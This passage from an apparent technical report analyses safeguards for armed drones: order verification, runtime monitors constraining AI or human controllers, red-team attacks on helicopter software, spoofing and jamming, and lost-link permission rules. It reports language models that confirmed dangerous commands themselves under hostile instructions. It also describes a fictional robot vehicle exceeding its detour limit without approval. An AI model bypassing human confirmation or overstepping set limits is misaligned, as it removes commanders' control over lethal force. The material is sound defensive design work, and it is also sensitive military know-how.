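The experiments used capture the flag on a grid rather than a military operation, and the Naval Postgraduate School's lists of goals are simpler than many temporal-logic formulas. Trained staff might also do better on orders they see every day. But the experiments give designers good reason to test whether operators can find mistakes planted in an order, instead of assuming that a readable format is enough. The test should include plenty of faulty orders, since a person who approves everything will score well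 if most orders are correct.

An operator can also be given a narrower task, such as checking that a grid reference matches the one they ordered. This requires comparing two numbers, whereas judging whether a set of rules will always produce the right behaviour requires imagining many possible situations. The narrower check doesn't establish that the whole mission is sound, but it is a much better way to catch a copying error.

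### Three ways to catch order E

In order E, the crew orders an attack on the correct grid reference, but software changes one digit. Suppose the crew gives 4732 1865, where each group of four digits is a distance in units of 10 m. The software changes it to 4732 1965, which moves the aim point 1 km north but keeps it inside the mission area.

In a read-back, the crew compares the machine's version of the order with the original. The crew would hear or see "4732 1965" and could reject it. This works only if the read-back comes from the final order. If a language model summarises the order, it may repeat the crew's original number even though the machine's command contains a different one. Ordinary software should therefore extract the number directly from the command. In the strongest version, the drone sends back the order stored in its memory, which would also reveal a digit that changed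 on board.

The read-back also has to reach a person. The server in Ramos Silva and Burke's study requires a second confirmation for dangerous commands, but it sends the request to the language model. In tests with hostile instructions, some models confirmed the dangerous commands themselves. For an attack order, a person should confirm on a separate device that the translating model can't operate.

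A simulation preview shows the crew where the drone will fly and where the weapon should land. On a map 1,000 pixels wide that covers the 10 km mission area, a 1 km error moves the aim point by 100 pixels, while changing the last digit of a coordinate by one moves it by a single pixel. Even the larger shift could go unnoticed if the map shows only the new aim point, because a point in the wrong field looks like any other target, so the preview should also mark the radar's position from the original reconnaissance report. The preview is most useful for catching errors in a route or sequence, which are hard to notice in a list of numbers.

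Independent re-translation uses a second program to convert the original order, then compares the two results. A computer can compare all eight digits of the reference exactly every time. Suppose each program changes one random digit in 1 per cent of orders, and that their errors are unrelated. There are 72 possible single-digit errors, so both programs would produce the same wrong reference in about one order in 720,000.

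The calculation fails if both programs start from the same mistaken transcript. If they share a speech recogniser that gets a digit wrong in one of every thousand orders, both will produce the same wrong reference at that rate. The second program should therefore start from the crew's recorded speech and use a different recogniser.

| Where the digit changes | Read-back | Preview | Re-translation |
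|---|---|---|---|
| During translation | Catches it if the crew compares the digits carefully | Catches large shifts if the map also shows the intended target | Catches it unless both programs make the same error |
| In the station, after approval | Catches it only if the drone sends back its stored order | Misses it | Misses it unless the station compares the final message again |
| On board the drone | Catches it only if the drone sends back its stored order | Misses it | Misses it unless the drone's stored order is part of the comparison |

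A read-back from the drone is the best single defence here because it covers the whole path. It depends on a working return link and the crew's attention, and it takes time, which may be a problem with a moving target. Re-translation can take over part of the comparison, but it needs a second system and the original order.

A check digit may be a simpler way to catch a changed digit than any of these methods. The device that first records the target's position multiplies the eight digits of the grid reference by 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 2, adds the results and divides the sum by 11. The remainder becomes a ninth symbol, with a letter standing for ten. For 4732 1865 the remainder is 3, and for 4732 1965 it is 7. If the symbol travels with the grid reference, the drone can repeat the calculation just before release and reject any reference with a single changed digit. Malicious software could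 calculate a new symbol to match its false reference, and the method can't help if the crew chose the wrong target.

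## Enforcement: keeping the vehicle inside its limits during the mission

A drone can leave the mission area while carrying out an order that arrived intact and is within every limit. Suppose the example drone has fixed wings and its crew sends it to a point 50 m inside the eastern boundary. The parameter check accepts the coordinates, but the drone can't stop in the air. If it reaches the point flying east at 25 m/s and only then starts a moderately banked turn, it moves another 110 m east before it is flying parallel to the boundary, which puts it 60 m outside.

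Wind and faults can also take a drone outside the mission area. If a fault keeps the autopilot from correcting for a 10 m/s crosswind, the drone drifts 600 m sideways in a minute. A drone can also leave the area when it changes its own route. Because the area is a rectangle, a straight line between two points inside it stays inside, but a detour around a thunderstorm might not.

Even with better testing before the flight, the drone would need a runtime monitor, a component that watches it during the mission and blocks or overrides actions outside its limits. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) argues that systems often fail because nobody can specify every requirement correctly and completely, so they work well until an assumption about their surroundings stops holding. For software that learns, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes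 that neither good design nor testing nor mathematical verification can guarantee that the system will behave only as anticipated.

### A complicated controller with a simple backup

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. In a common version, the drone repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes an action, such as continuing east. This controller can be a pilot, an ordinary autopilot or an AI system, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
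2. The monitor predicts the drone's path if it takes this action briefly and then flies a backup manoeuvre, such as a level turn.
3. If the whole predicted path stays within the limits, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it doesn't, a backup controller takes over and flies the manoeuvre, which engineers have verified in advance.
5. The main controller regains control once the danger has passed or an operator releases it.

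This is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as a capable but unverified controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, applies the idea to unmanned aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) says the standard's 2017 edition uses a safety monitor and one or more deterministic recovery functions to contain a complex function that may learn or adapt. Deterministic functions always produce the same output from the same inputs, which makes them much easier to test.

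The approach is attractive because engineers can replace the main controller without verifying the monitor and backup again. AI controllers are already flying full-size jets. Taylor (2026) reported in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* that in July 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced flight tests of an F-16 controlled by an AI agent. A pilot in the cockpit can switch the AI off, but an unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board and its radio link may fail, so it needs an onboard backup.

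The prediction in step 2 is essential because a vehicle can be inside its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't be stopped in time. The monitor therefore has to test whether the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. The backup must also end in something the vehicle can keep doing, such as hovering for a quadcopter or circling for a winged drone.

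Fighter jets already carry a system of this kind. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Limits on weapon release are simpler to enforce than limits on flight, since the monitor only has to withhold the release signal. But the monitor must finish its checks before it passes the signal, because no backup manoeuvre can undo a release.

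### A test pilot attacks the limits

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2024 test of a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g force and position. The position limit was a geofence, a boundary that exists only in software.

Guardrails doesn't switch abruptly from pilot to backup. It mixes their commands:

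command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ depends on the smallest safety margin that the software predicts along the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. With a large margin, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks, λ rises, reaching 1 when no margin is left. For example, if the pilot commands a roll to the right at 20 degrees a second and the backup commands one to the left at 10 degrees a second, a λ of 0.5 makes the jet roll right at 5 degrees a second.

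| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Brief excesses of a fraction of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor | Stayed inside, with mild bouncing near a limit |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Stayed inside |
| Geofence, altitude floor and g force together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | Geofence and floor held, g force slightly over |

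Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, so they evidently don't count the small g excesses as failures. The excesses occurred because Guardrails modeled the jet's response to its commands as simpler than it is. Enforcing a slightly stricter limit would compensate for the difference. The bouncing came from letting the pilot keep some control near the boundary. A faster rise in λ would reduce it but leave the pilot with less control.

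The tests are good evidence that a monitor can hold a boundary against a determined pilot in a fast aircraft, but weaker evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the tests were independent and equally difficult, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A human flew every test, so the tests didn't show how well Guardrails would constrain an AI controller. Guardrails' model of the aircraft also ignored wind. Singletary runs a company that develops such systems, which is a reason to want the tests repeated independently.

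### How early the drone has to turn

If the parameter check fails to reject order D, which sends the drone 3 km outside its area, or if the route planner adds the same point after the check, the monitor has to turn the drone back before it reaches the boundary. For a drone flying straight at the boundary, the distance it needs is:

buffer = position error + speed × delay + turn radius

The delay is the time from measuring the position to starting the turn. The radius of a level turn is v<sup>2</sup>/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is gravity (9.81 m/s<sup>2</sup>) and φ is the bank angle. A drone flying straight at a boundary gets one radius closer during the turn before it is flying parallel to the boundary.

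With a position error of 5 m, a delay of 0.5 seconds and a bank of 30 degrees, the results are:

| | 25 m/s | 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 5 m | 5 m |
| Distance flown during the delay | 12.5 m | 25 m |
| Turn radius | 110 m | 441 m |
| Buffer | 128 m | 471 m |
| Share of the 60 km² mission area inside the buffer | 7% | 24% |

Doubling the speed makes the buffer 3.7 times as wide, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. A perfect position fix would narrow the buffer by only 5 m, while banking at 45 degrees instead of 30 would cut the slower drone's buffer to 81 m. But the steeper turn requires lift equal to 1.41 times the drone's weight, compared with 1.15 times at 30 degrees, and a heavily loaded drone may not be able to generate that much.

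Wind makes a bigger difference. If a 10 m/s wind blows the slower drone towards the boundary, the drone keeps drifting outwards even when its nose points along the boundary, so it has to turn further. This increases the buffer it needs from 128 m to about 211 m. A monitor with a fixed buffer of 128 m would let this drone leave the area even if every part of the monitor worked as designed.

The drone can enter the buffer if its heading leaves it enough room to turn. If it approaches the boundary at an angle of 30 degrees in still air, it needs only about 26 m to turn parallel. A monitor that takes heading into account can therefore let the drone search close to the edge, as long as the drone doesn't fly straight at the edge.

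In still air, the monitor would turn the drone in order D about five seconds before it reached the boundary. The main controller would still have the forbidden destination in memory, so if the monitor returned control immediately, the drone would head for the boundary again and the monitor would have to keep turning it back. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, which keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met. For order D, a sensible condition would be that the crew has sent a new destination.

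Time limits need a buffer too. A drone that is 9 km from its exit, flies at 25 m/s and has to leave the area by 06:00 must head for the exit by 05:54. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most monitors focus on dangers to the vehicle itself, such as collisions. It proposes a monitor for cars that tests whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle finish its mission within the remaining budget and avoid restricted regions. A drone would need a similar test to refuse a detour at 05:53 that would make it miss its deadline.

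### Conditions for a trustworthy checker

A correct buffer is no use if the main controller can bypass the monitor. Computer security has three classic conditions for a trustworthy checker, known as a reference monitor:

- **It sees every action.** If the camera computer has its own cable to the weapon rack, a monitor on the flight computer can't stop a release signal sent through that cable.
- **Nothing that it checks can alter it.** If the route planner can write to the monitor's memory, a fault in the planner could move the boundary.
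- **It is small enough to verify.** Engineers have to be able to examine every case, which they can do for a comparison of coordinates but not for a large AI model.

The third condition restricts which mission parameters a monitor can enforce reliably. The monitor can check area, time and the number of releases with short calculations. To enforce the limit on target types, it would need a classifier, which is the kind of software it was meant to constrain. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that deciding whether to intervene can itself involve uncertainty and require a complex function. In that case, proving that the monitor works is at least as hard as proving that the original controller does.

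### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

Between 2013 and 2017, DARPA tested on a real helicopter whether software could be unalterable and verifiable. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter about 10 m long that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired a "red team" of professional attackers to find weaknesses, and they broke into the original software within an hour (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

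The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which handles the radio and camera. The HACMS researchers and Boeing engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers have machine-checked proofs that the code does what its specification requires. They also proved that a program can't gain authority or change data beyond what the access policy allows. The kernel enforces the policy with capabilities, the protected references that Hardy recommended.

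The engineers then divided the mission software into compartments and connected them only where the design required. Cofer and colleagues also modelled NATO's levels of control and verified that the helicopter would not act on a message from a station that lacked the necessary level. This onboard check would stop order C, the steering order from a video station.

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team attacked the rebuilt helicopter for six weeks without success. DARPA then gave the attackers access to the camera's compartment, but they couldn't break out of it. In February 2017 the researchers repeated the test in flight with people on board. Malicious camera software tried to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace, while a virus from an infected USB device tried to spread from the data-logging software. The attacks affected some subsystems but not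 the safety of the flight.

The red team had the source code and design documents, so the result didn't depend on keeping the design secret. The flight computer, however, ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the designers accepted because outsiders could reach it only through the mission computer. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified, and no proof covered the whole system. DARPA's claim that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera compartment therefore holds only if the hardware and the unverified parts worked as expected.

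Cofer and colleagues also assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the helicopter, because they thought it wrong to restrict in advance what a military user might need to do. Order D would therefore pass if the crew sent it. The camera's false route failed because the camera had no authority to set a route; no software compared the route with a boundary. A designer could add that check by putting a mission monitor in its own seL4 compartment, between the mission software and the flight computer. The kernel would keep other programs from altering the monitor, and the monitor would reject routes outside the area.

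DARPA has since used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025), whose predecessor company worked on HACMS, reported a first integration of seL4 with its RapidEdge mission software under a later DARPA programme. In June 2025 DARPA announced seed funding for defence companies to try such tools and measure the work involved (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). A DARPA official called the technology "ready for widespread adoption", but adoption seems to have been slow, since the agency was still paying companies to try it eight years after the helicopter flight.

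### A correct monitor with a false position

A monitor whose code has been proved correct can still act on false inputs. If false satellite signals shift the drone's calculated position 3 km to the west, the monitor will let it cross the eastern boundary and will turn it back 3 km too early on the western side. Because the monitor overrides the crew, anyone who can falsify the position can also use the monitor to force the drone off course.

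The boundary itself can also be false. Shrestha and colleagues point out that drone systems often keep no-fly zones in databases, and an intruder who can edit the database can switch a zone off. Signing the boundary file would expose such a change, but the drone's surroundings have no equivalent signature.

The drone can compare satellite positions with an independent estimate, either from accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure its movements without any outside signal, or from matching camera images of the ground to a stored map. A sudden jump of 3 km is easy to reject, because a drone at 25 m/s needs two minutes to fly that far. A slow shift is harder to detect, because the estimate from the accelerometers and gyroscopes also drifts. These comparisons need as much verification as the monitor, and *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* suggests assigning them to a separate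 "input assurance" function.

The designer must also decide what an area monitor should do after a bad position is detected. Auto GCAS won't start a recovery if a system it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. But switching off an area monitor for the same reason would remove the boundary just when the drone is most likely to cross it. A better design would treat flying and firing differently. The monitor could stop forcing turns that rely on the doubtful position, warn the crew and withhold weapon release until the position sources agree. Not firing is safe for the people below wherever the drone is, although the drone's side may lose a chance to destroy the radar.

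### When the backup manoeuvre is the danger

In combat, a forced turn can take a drone towards an air-defence battery or into the path of a friendly aircraft. It can also interrupt an attack. If the monitor turns a drone away while it is guiding a falling bomb with a laser, the laser may lose the target and the bomb could land somewhere unintended. A drone flying straight at 25 m/s covers a kilometre during a 40-second fall. The monitor should therefore check before release that the drone can guide the bomb all the way down without reaching the boundary.

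The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere and third to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot warned that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore had pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that the system should step in no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

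An off switch is harder to justify for an area limit than for Auto GCAS. A pilot who turns off Auto GCAS mainly risks their own life, but a crew that turns off a drone's area limit puts people outside the area at risk. An off switch would also make order D possible again with one extra command. If a crew can suspend the limit, doing so should require the same authority as approving a larger area.

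More backup manoeuvres would give the drone a better chance of finding a safe one. F-16s use a single manoeuvre to avoid the ground, but a related system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine. Each added manoeuvre must be verified, and in combat the drone may lack the information about threats that it needs to choose between them. Even a well-tested manoeuvre can cause a problem that its designers didn't account for. On some of the VISTA flights the jet lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

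Planners can also deal with part of the problem before take-off by approving two boundaries. The drone could search and attack only inside the inner boundary, but could enter the strip between the two to escape a missile. A strip 1 km wide around the example area would add about 35 km² of airspace, and the commander would have to coordinate its use with other aircraft. Where the boundary follows a neutral country's border, there may be no room for a strip. The commander then has to decide in advance whether the drone should cross the border to escape or stay inside and risk being shot down.

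## Lost contact and failing sensors: when permissions should shrink and return

Commanders want autonomy most when an enemy jams the radio link, because a drone that needs constant instructions is useless then. But jamming also stops people from correcting the drone. The crew can't tell it that a clinic has opened beside the target, and the commander can't withdraw an approval. Under the Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide, whoever controls an unmanned system can rescind or transfer an authorisation "at any time", which is impossible without a link. Credentials that expire limit how long an old permission lasts, but they also end the permissions of an honest crew.

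The drone therefore has to adjust its own permission state, the set of actions its software may take at a given moment without new human input. Designers have to decide before the mission which permissions the drone loses when its link or sensors fail, and what must happen before it regains them.

### Return, circle, land or continue

A hill can interrupt a radio link for a few seconds, so an autopilot usually waits before it treats the link as lost. If the example drone waits ten seconds at 25 m/s, it flies 250 m before it carries out a response chosen before take-off.

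| Response | Main advantage | Risk for an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The crew gets the drone back | An enemy can send it home with a jammer, and a false position can lead it to the wrong place with its weapons aboard |
| Circle and wait | The link may recover | It uses up fuel and is an easy target for air defences |
| Land at once | The flight ends quickly | The enemy or civilians may find the weapons |
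| Continue the mission | Jamming the link doesn't stop it | Nobody can call off an attack if the situation changes |

Designers often combine these responses, for instance by having the drone circle for a few minutes and then return. The mission parameters still apply, so if the link fails at 05:50 when the example drone is 9 km from its exit, it can circle for only four minutes before it has to leave.

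A drone could also continue to the search area and take photographs with weapon release disabled. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't stay within its limits must stop or ask an operator, so if jamming prevents it from asking, it must stop. To keep the option of attacking, a commander would have to give the necessary instructions before contact is lost.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes advance control directives, which would formally record what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. She models them on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

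She argues that people can't do careful moral and legal reasoning as fast as a machine acts, but they can do it before the operation. The commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They could slow down a simulated fast engagement or speed up a long patrol so that people could follow each decision. There is a precedent in medicine for binding instructions about future events in which somebody may die. By signing the directive, the commander would accept responsibility for what the system does under it.

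The directive would describe the system's capabilities and weaknesses, its intended terrain and weather, the authorised missions and their parameters, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander. During the mission, the system would compare its surroundings with the conditions in the directive. Once contact returned, it would hand over a record of its actions.

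In the example mission, a directive might allow the drone to complete an attack after losing its link if three conditions hold: the crew picked the target less than 60 seconds ago, the camera has followed it without a break, and the drone's position error is below 10 m. Software can test all three, but they don't cover a clinic that opened that morning or an enemy crew that is surrendering.

Devitt acknowledges the objection that conditions change. She cites evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect important outcomes, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. War is probably harder to plan for, since an enemy tries to create situations the planners didn't expect. Devitt responds that designers can restrict a machine to functions people can plan for, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement.

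This response works best for narrow tasks, such as a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples. It is less convincing for a drone that searches roads for two hours. A doctor may realise that a patient did not have the present situation in mind when signing a directive, but a drone can detect a change only if its sensors measure it and its software has a rule for it.

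The medical comparison also has a weakness, because patients bear the main risk of the directives they sign, while a weapon's directive would permit force against other people, who haven't agreed to anything. Advance care directives emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse unwanted treatment. The precedent therefore supports directives that forbid attacks better than directives that permit them. Devitt accepts that the analogy may be flawed, and she doesn't endorse any particular weapon. She claims that if using an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it.

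### A detour that the commander approved afterwards

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's term for a looser arrangement based on mission command, in which a commander sets a purpose and limits and lets subordinates choose the method. It illustrates this arrangement with a fictional story about an unarmed robotic vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to surgery.

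The commander chooses a partly hidden off-road route and puts concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It soon slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it sends another saying it is going ahead. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

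Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly. The breach was small. On a one-hour trip, a 7 per cent detour takes 4.2 minutes, which is 72 seconds over the limit. The soldier could have died if the vehicle had stopped to wait for a reply, and a human driver would probably have gone ahead too.

The later approval authorised the rest of the detour, but not the part the vehicle had already driven. It showed that the vehicle's choice matched the commander's wishes, and it made the commander answerable for that choice. If approval could authorise an action after the fact, the same action on the same information would be authorised or unauthorised depending on the commander's later answer, which a check that runs before the action can't use. Commanders may also find it easier to approve a breach that turned out well.

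Hepworth and colleagues call the detour "originally unapproved", so they evidently read the limit as more than a duty to report. But one could argue that the vehicle never needed approval, because its orders were to notify the commander, not to wait. The commander could have removed the doubt by adding, "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10 per cent while the soldier is stable." This small advance control directive would have given the vehicle permission before it left the track.

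The rule in the story would be dangerous in an armed drone because it gives the vehicle more freedom when contact is lost, so an enemy could give the drone permission to attack by jamming the link. The ambulance could also have turned back if the commander had refused the detour, but a refusal would come too late to stop a bomb that had already been dropped.

### Contract at once, recover slowly

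Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues for the opposite rule in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He says a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence behind it fails, and regain it only after stronger proof that conditions are good again. In June he made a related proposal, also for the institute, that a weapon should pause before a high-stakes action and abort it if authorisation doesn't arrive in time. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce this, so that nobody could talk the model out of it.

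The August article deals with recovery because a drone's readings can hover around a threshold. If one reading is enough to restore a permission, the drone may switch back and forth between being allowed to fire and not, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Thermostats avoid this with hysteresis, meaning separate thresholds for switching on and off. A heater might start at 19 degrees and stop at 21, so small changes around 20 have no effect. Flapping also gives the enemy some control over a weapon, since a jammer operator can choose when it is allowed to fire by pausing the jamming for a moment.

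Oktenli sets four requirements:

1. Designers list the evidence that each type of action needs. Navigation might need only working motion sensors, while an attack might also need a reliable position, a current target track and an operator's approval.
2. They write separate rules for losing and regaining a permission. A failure takes effect immediately, but recovery needs good evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or a combination of these.
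3. The software ties each restored permission to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, position, AI model version or rules change before the weapon fires, the permission lapses.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They record which actions the weapon is allowed to take throughout a jamming attack, and look for permissions that return too early.

The third requirement covers a case that authentication misses. An attack order's tag stays valid when the target drives away, but a permission tied to the target track would end when the camera loses the vehicle. Taken literally, though, the requirement is too strict, because Oktenli says the sensor frame must not change, and a camera taking 30 frames a second replaces its frame every 33 milliseconds. Designers would have to define which changes matter, such as a break in the track or a movement of more than 5 m.

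He doesn't propose one recovery time for all weapons. A ship's gun facing a wave of missiles can't wait as long as a loitering munition near a village.

### Order F on a timeline

In order F, the crew orders an attack on good evidence, but the drone loses its link and position fix before it fires. In this example, the target is a parked radar vehicle and the drone checks its link and position once a second. The table compares two recovery rules. Both block weapon release at the first bad reading, but one allows it again after a single good reading and the other after 30 seconds of good readings.

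| Time | Event | One good reading | 30 seconds of good readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:40:00 | The crew orders the attack | Release allowed | Release allowed |
| 04:40:20 | Jamming starts and smoke hides the target | Blocked | Blocked |
| 04:41:00 | Jamming pauses for four seconds | Allowed | Blocked |
| 04:41:04 | Jamming resumes | Blocked | Blocked |
| 04:42:10 | Jamming ends | Allowed | Blocked |
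| 04:42:40 | Readings have been good for 30 seconds | Allowed | Allowed |

With the faster rule, the drone can fire during the four-second pause, even though nobody has seen the target for 40 seconds. A vehicle at 36 km/h covers 400 m in that time. Four seconds is also too short for the crew to study the video and call off the attack. The slower rule prevents this but keeps the weapon blocked for half a minute after the jamming has really ended, and a moving target could escape in that time.

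Good link and position readings don't make order F valid again. At 04:42:40 the drone can navigate and contact its crew, but it lost sight of the radar vehicle more than two minutes earlier. Under Oktenli's third requirement, the crew's approval lapsed when the drone lost the target track, so the crew would have to identify the vehicle again and send a new order.

A 30-second rule is very effective against random errors. Suppose the drone takes one reading a second, and each reading during jamming has a 10 per cent chance of looking good by accident. Over 30 seconds, the chance of at least one such reading is 96 per cent, while the chance of 30 in a row is practically zero. But an enemy who transmits false satellite signals can keep them consistent for 30 seconds. Every reading may then look good but be wrong, so the drone also needs an independent check on its position.

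The rule can also be too strict for working equipment. A working receiver that misses one reading in 20 at random would take 73 seconds on average to produce 30 good readings in a row. Designers could accept 28 good readings out of 30, which would shorten the wait but let more brief faults through.

### Jamming as a shield

If bad evidence disables a weapon, an enemy can jam continuously and create a sanctuary, an area where the weapon never fires. Oktenli answers that a weapon that kept its permission would still be jammed, and would fire without knowing enough about its target. He recommends planning a minimum set of useful actions instead. A drone barred from attacking could still navigate, watch the target, relay data or move to a better position. A drone could also keep permission to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

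Oktenli is right that jamming doesn't justify firing on poor evidence, but an enemy can still protect targets by jamming. In the example mission, if the drone can only watch, the radar will still be working at dawn, when friendly aircraft need to cross the valley. The commander would have to destroy the radar by other means, find the jammer or postpone the crossing.

Slow recovery can let an enemy maintain the sanctuary with less jamming. If one good reading restores the permission, the enemy has to jam almost continuously. If recovery takes 30 seconds, a one-second burst every 30 seconds keeps the weapon blocked, and the jammer is harder to find because it transmits only about 3 per cent of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and argues for slow recovery because well-timed gaps could otherwise restore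 permissions. But intermittent jamming can also keep permissions from returning when recovery is slow. Confirmation from an independent source could justify a shorter wait, though an enemy may be able to disrupt that source too.

Letting the drone attack using only its own sensors would weaken the sanctuary most, but it would also remove human judgement when nobody could correct a mistake. Oktenli doesn't specify which targets should qualify. Air-defence radars are a plausible candidate because they emit distinctive signals that a drone can detect without a link. But an enemy can imitate such signals, as in the Naval Postgraduate School's scenario of a hospital ship that appears to be a warship. The sensors also have to fail independently. Smoke can blind a camera and a laser rangefinder together, so having both adds little protection against smoke.

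### What tests require and what they have shown

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its data or deceiving it in operation. Testers must combine real equipment with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely. They must also support ways of monitoring a system in service, such as automatic disengagement or a return to a safer mode if it performs badly.

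Oktenli cites the manual as evidence that the Pentagon already requires most of what his proposal needs. That is broadly fair, but he writes that the manual directs testers to include cognitive electronic attack (jamming that adapts to its target), when the manual mentions it only as an example. The manual also has no rule for when a system may leave its safer mode and doesn't require testers to record permissions over time. A drone could therefore pass a test by shutting off its weapon correctly, even if one good reading would switch it back on.

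The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Its procedures therefore wouldn't cover a language model that translates attack orders. The Department of Defense (2025) also has a guidebook for tests during development, whose methods include runtime assurance and adversarial testing.

The evidence for slow recovery comes from simulations by Oktenli, who proposed the design and has filed provisional patents on it. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal to DARPA, reports 350 simulated runs of a system that reduces a vehicle's permissions step by step and restores them only after a period of sustained trust in its sensors. The rate of unsafe actions was 3.4 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent for a Simplex backup system and 42.3 per cent for a simple on-off threshold. These figures don't isolate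 the benefit of slow recovery, because the system, unlike the others, also had several levels of permission.

No trials on a real weapon appear to have been published. Oktenli proposed 75 runs with a small rover that cost $484 in parts, using faults such as blocked sensors and lost communications. A motor command would count as unsafe if it exceeded the speed or turning limit for the rover's current permission level. That would test whether the rover obeys its limits, but not whether a drone can tell that its target has changed. The levels would also need redesigning for aircraft, since the lowest one switches off the motors. Under the proposal, the simulation would count as a good enough guide if the rover's rate of unsafe actions were no more than three times the simulated rate of 3.4 per cent, or about 10 per cent.

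## Intent: orders that pass every check and are still not what was meant

A drone with a perfect radio link, working sensors and a correct position keeps its permission to fire, so it can carry out order G, the attack on a radar vehicle beside an unlisted clinic. The order is genuine, the crew has permission to give it, and the attack lies within all five mission parameters. But a commander who approved a 500 m rule for protected sites would almost certainly not want this attack.

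### Three meanings of "intended"

A command can be "intended" in at least three senses:

- It was deliberate. Somebody decided to send it, as opposed to leaning on a button or having a faulty circuit send it.
- Its content is what the sender meant. If the crew means grid reference 4732 1865, the command contains 4732 1865.
- It serves the commander's purpose. Carrying it out in the present situation achieves what the commander wanted, without harm that the commander wanted to avoid.

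The crew deliberately sends order E, an attack order, but software changes a digit, so its content is no longer what the crew meant. Order G is exactly what the crew means to send, but neither the crew nor the commander knows about the clinic.

The sender and the commander are often different people. If an operator mishears the commander's "northern crossroads" as "southern crossroads" and enters that, the command matches what the operator means, so a read-back from the drone to that operator would reveal no error.

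### A signal that accidents are unlikely to produce

Nuclear weapons engineers have done the most careful work on how to tell whether a command was deliberate. In modern American weapons, a barrier isolates the firing electronics from outside electricity. A switch called a strong link keeps the firing circuit open until the switch receives the right signal. A nearby part called a weak link fails early in a fire or crash, which leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

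A simple "on" voltage would be poor evidence that anyone wanted to arm the weapon, because lightning or a burning cable can put a voltage on almost any wire. The strong link therefore requires a unique signal, a fixed sequence of two kinds of event, A and B. A sequence of 24 events has 2<sup>24</sup> possible versions, about 16.8 million.

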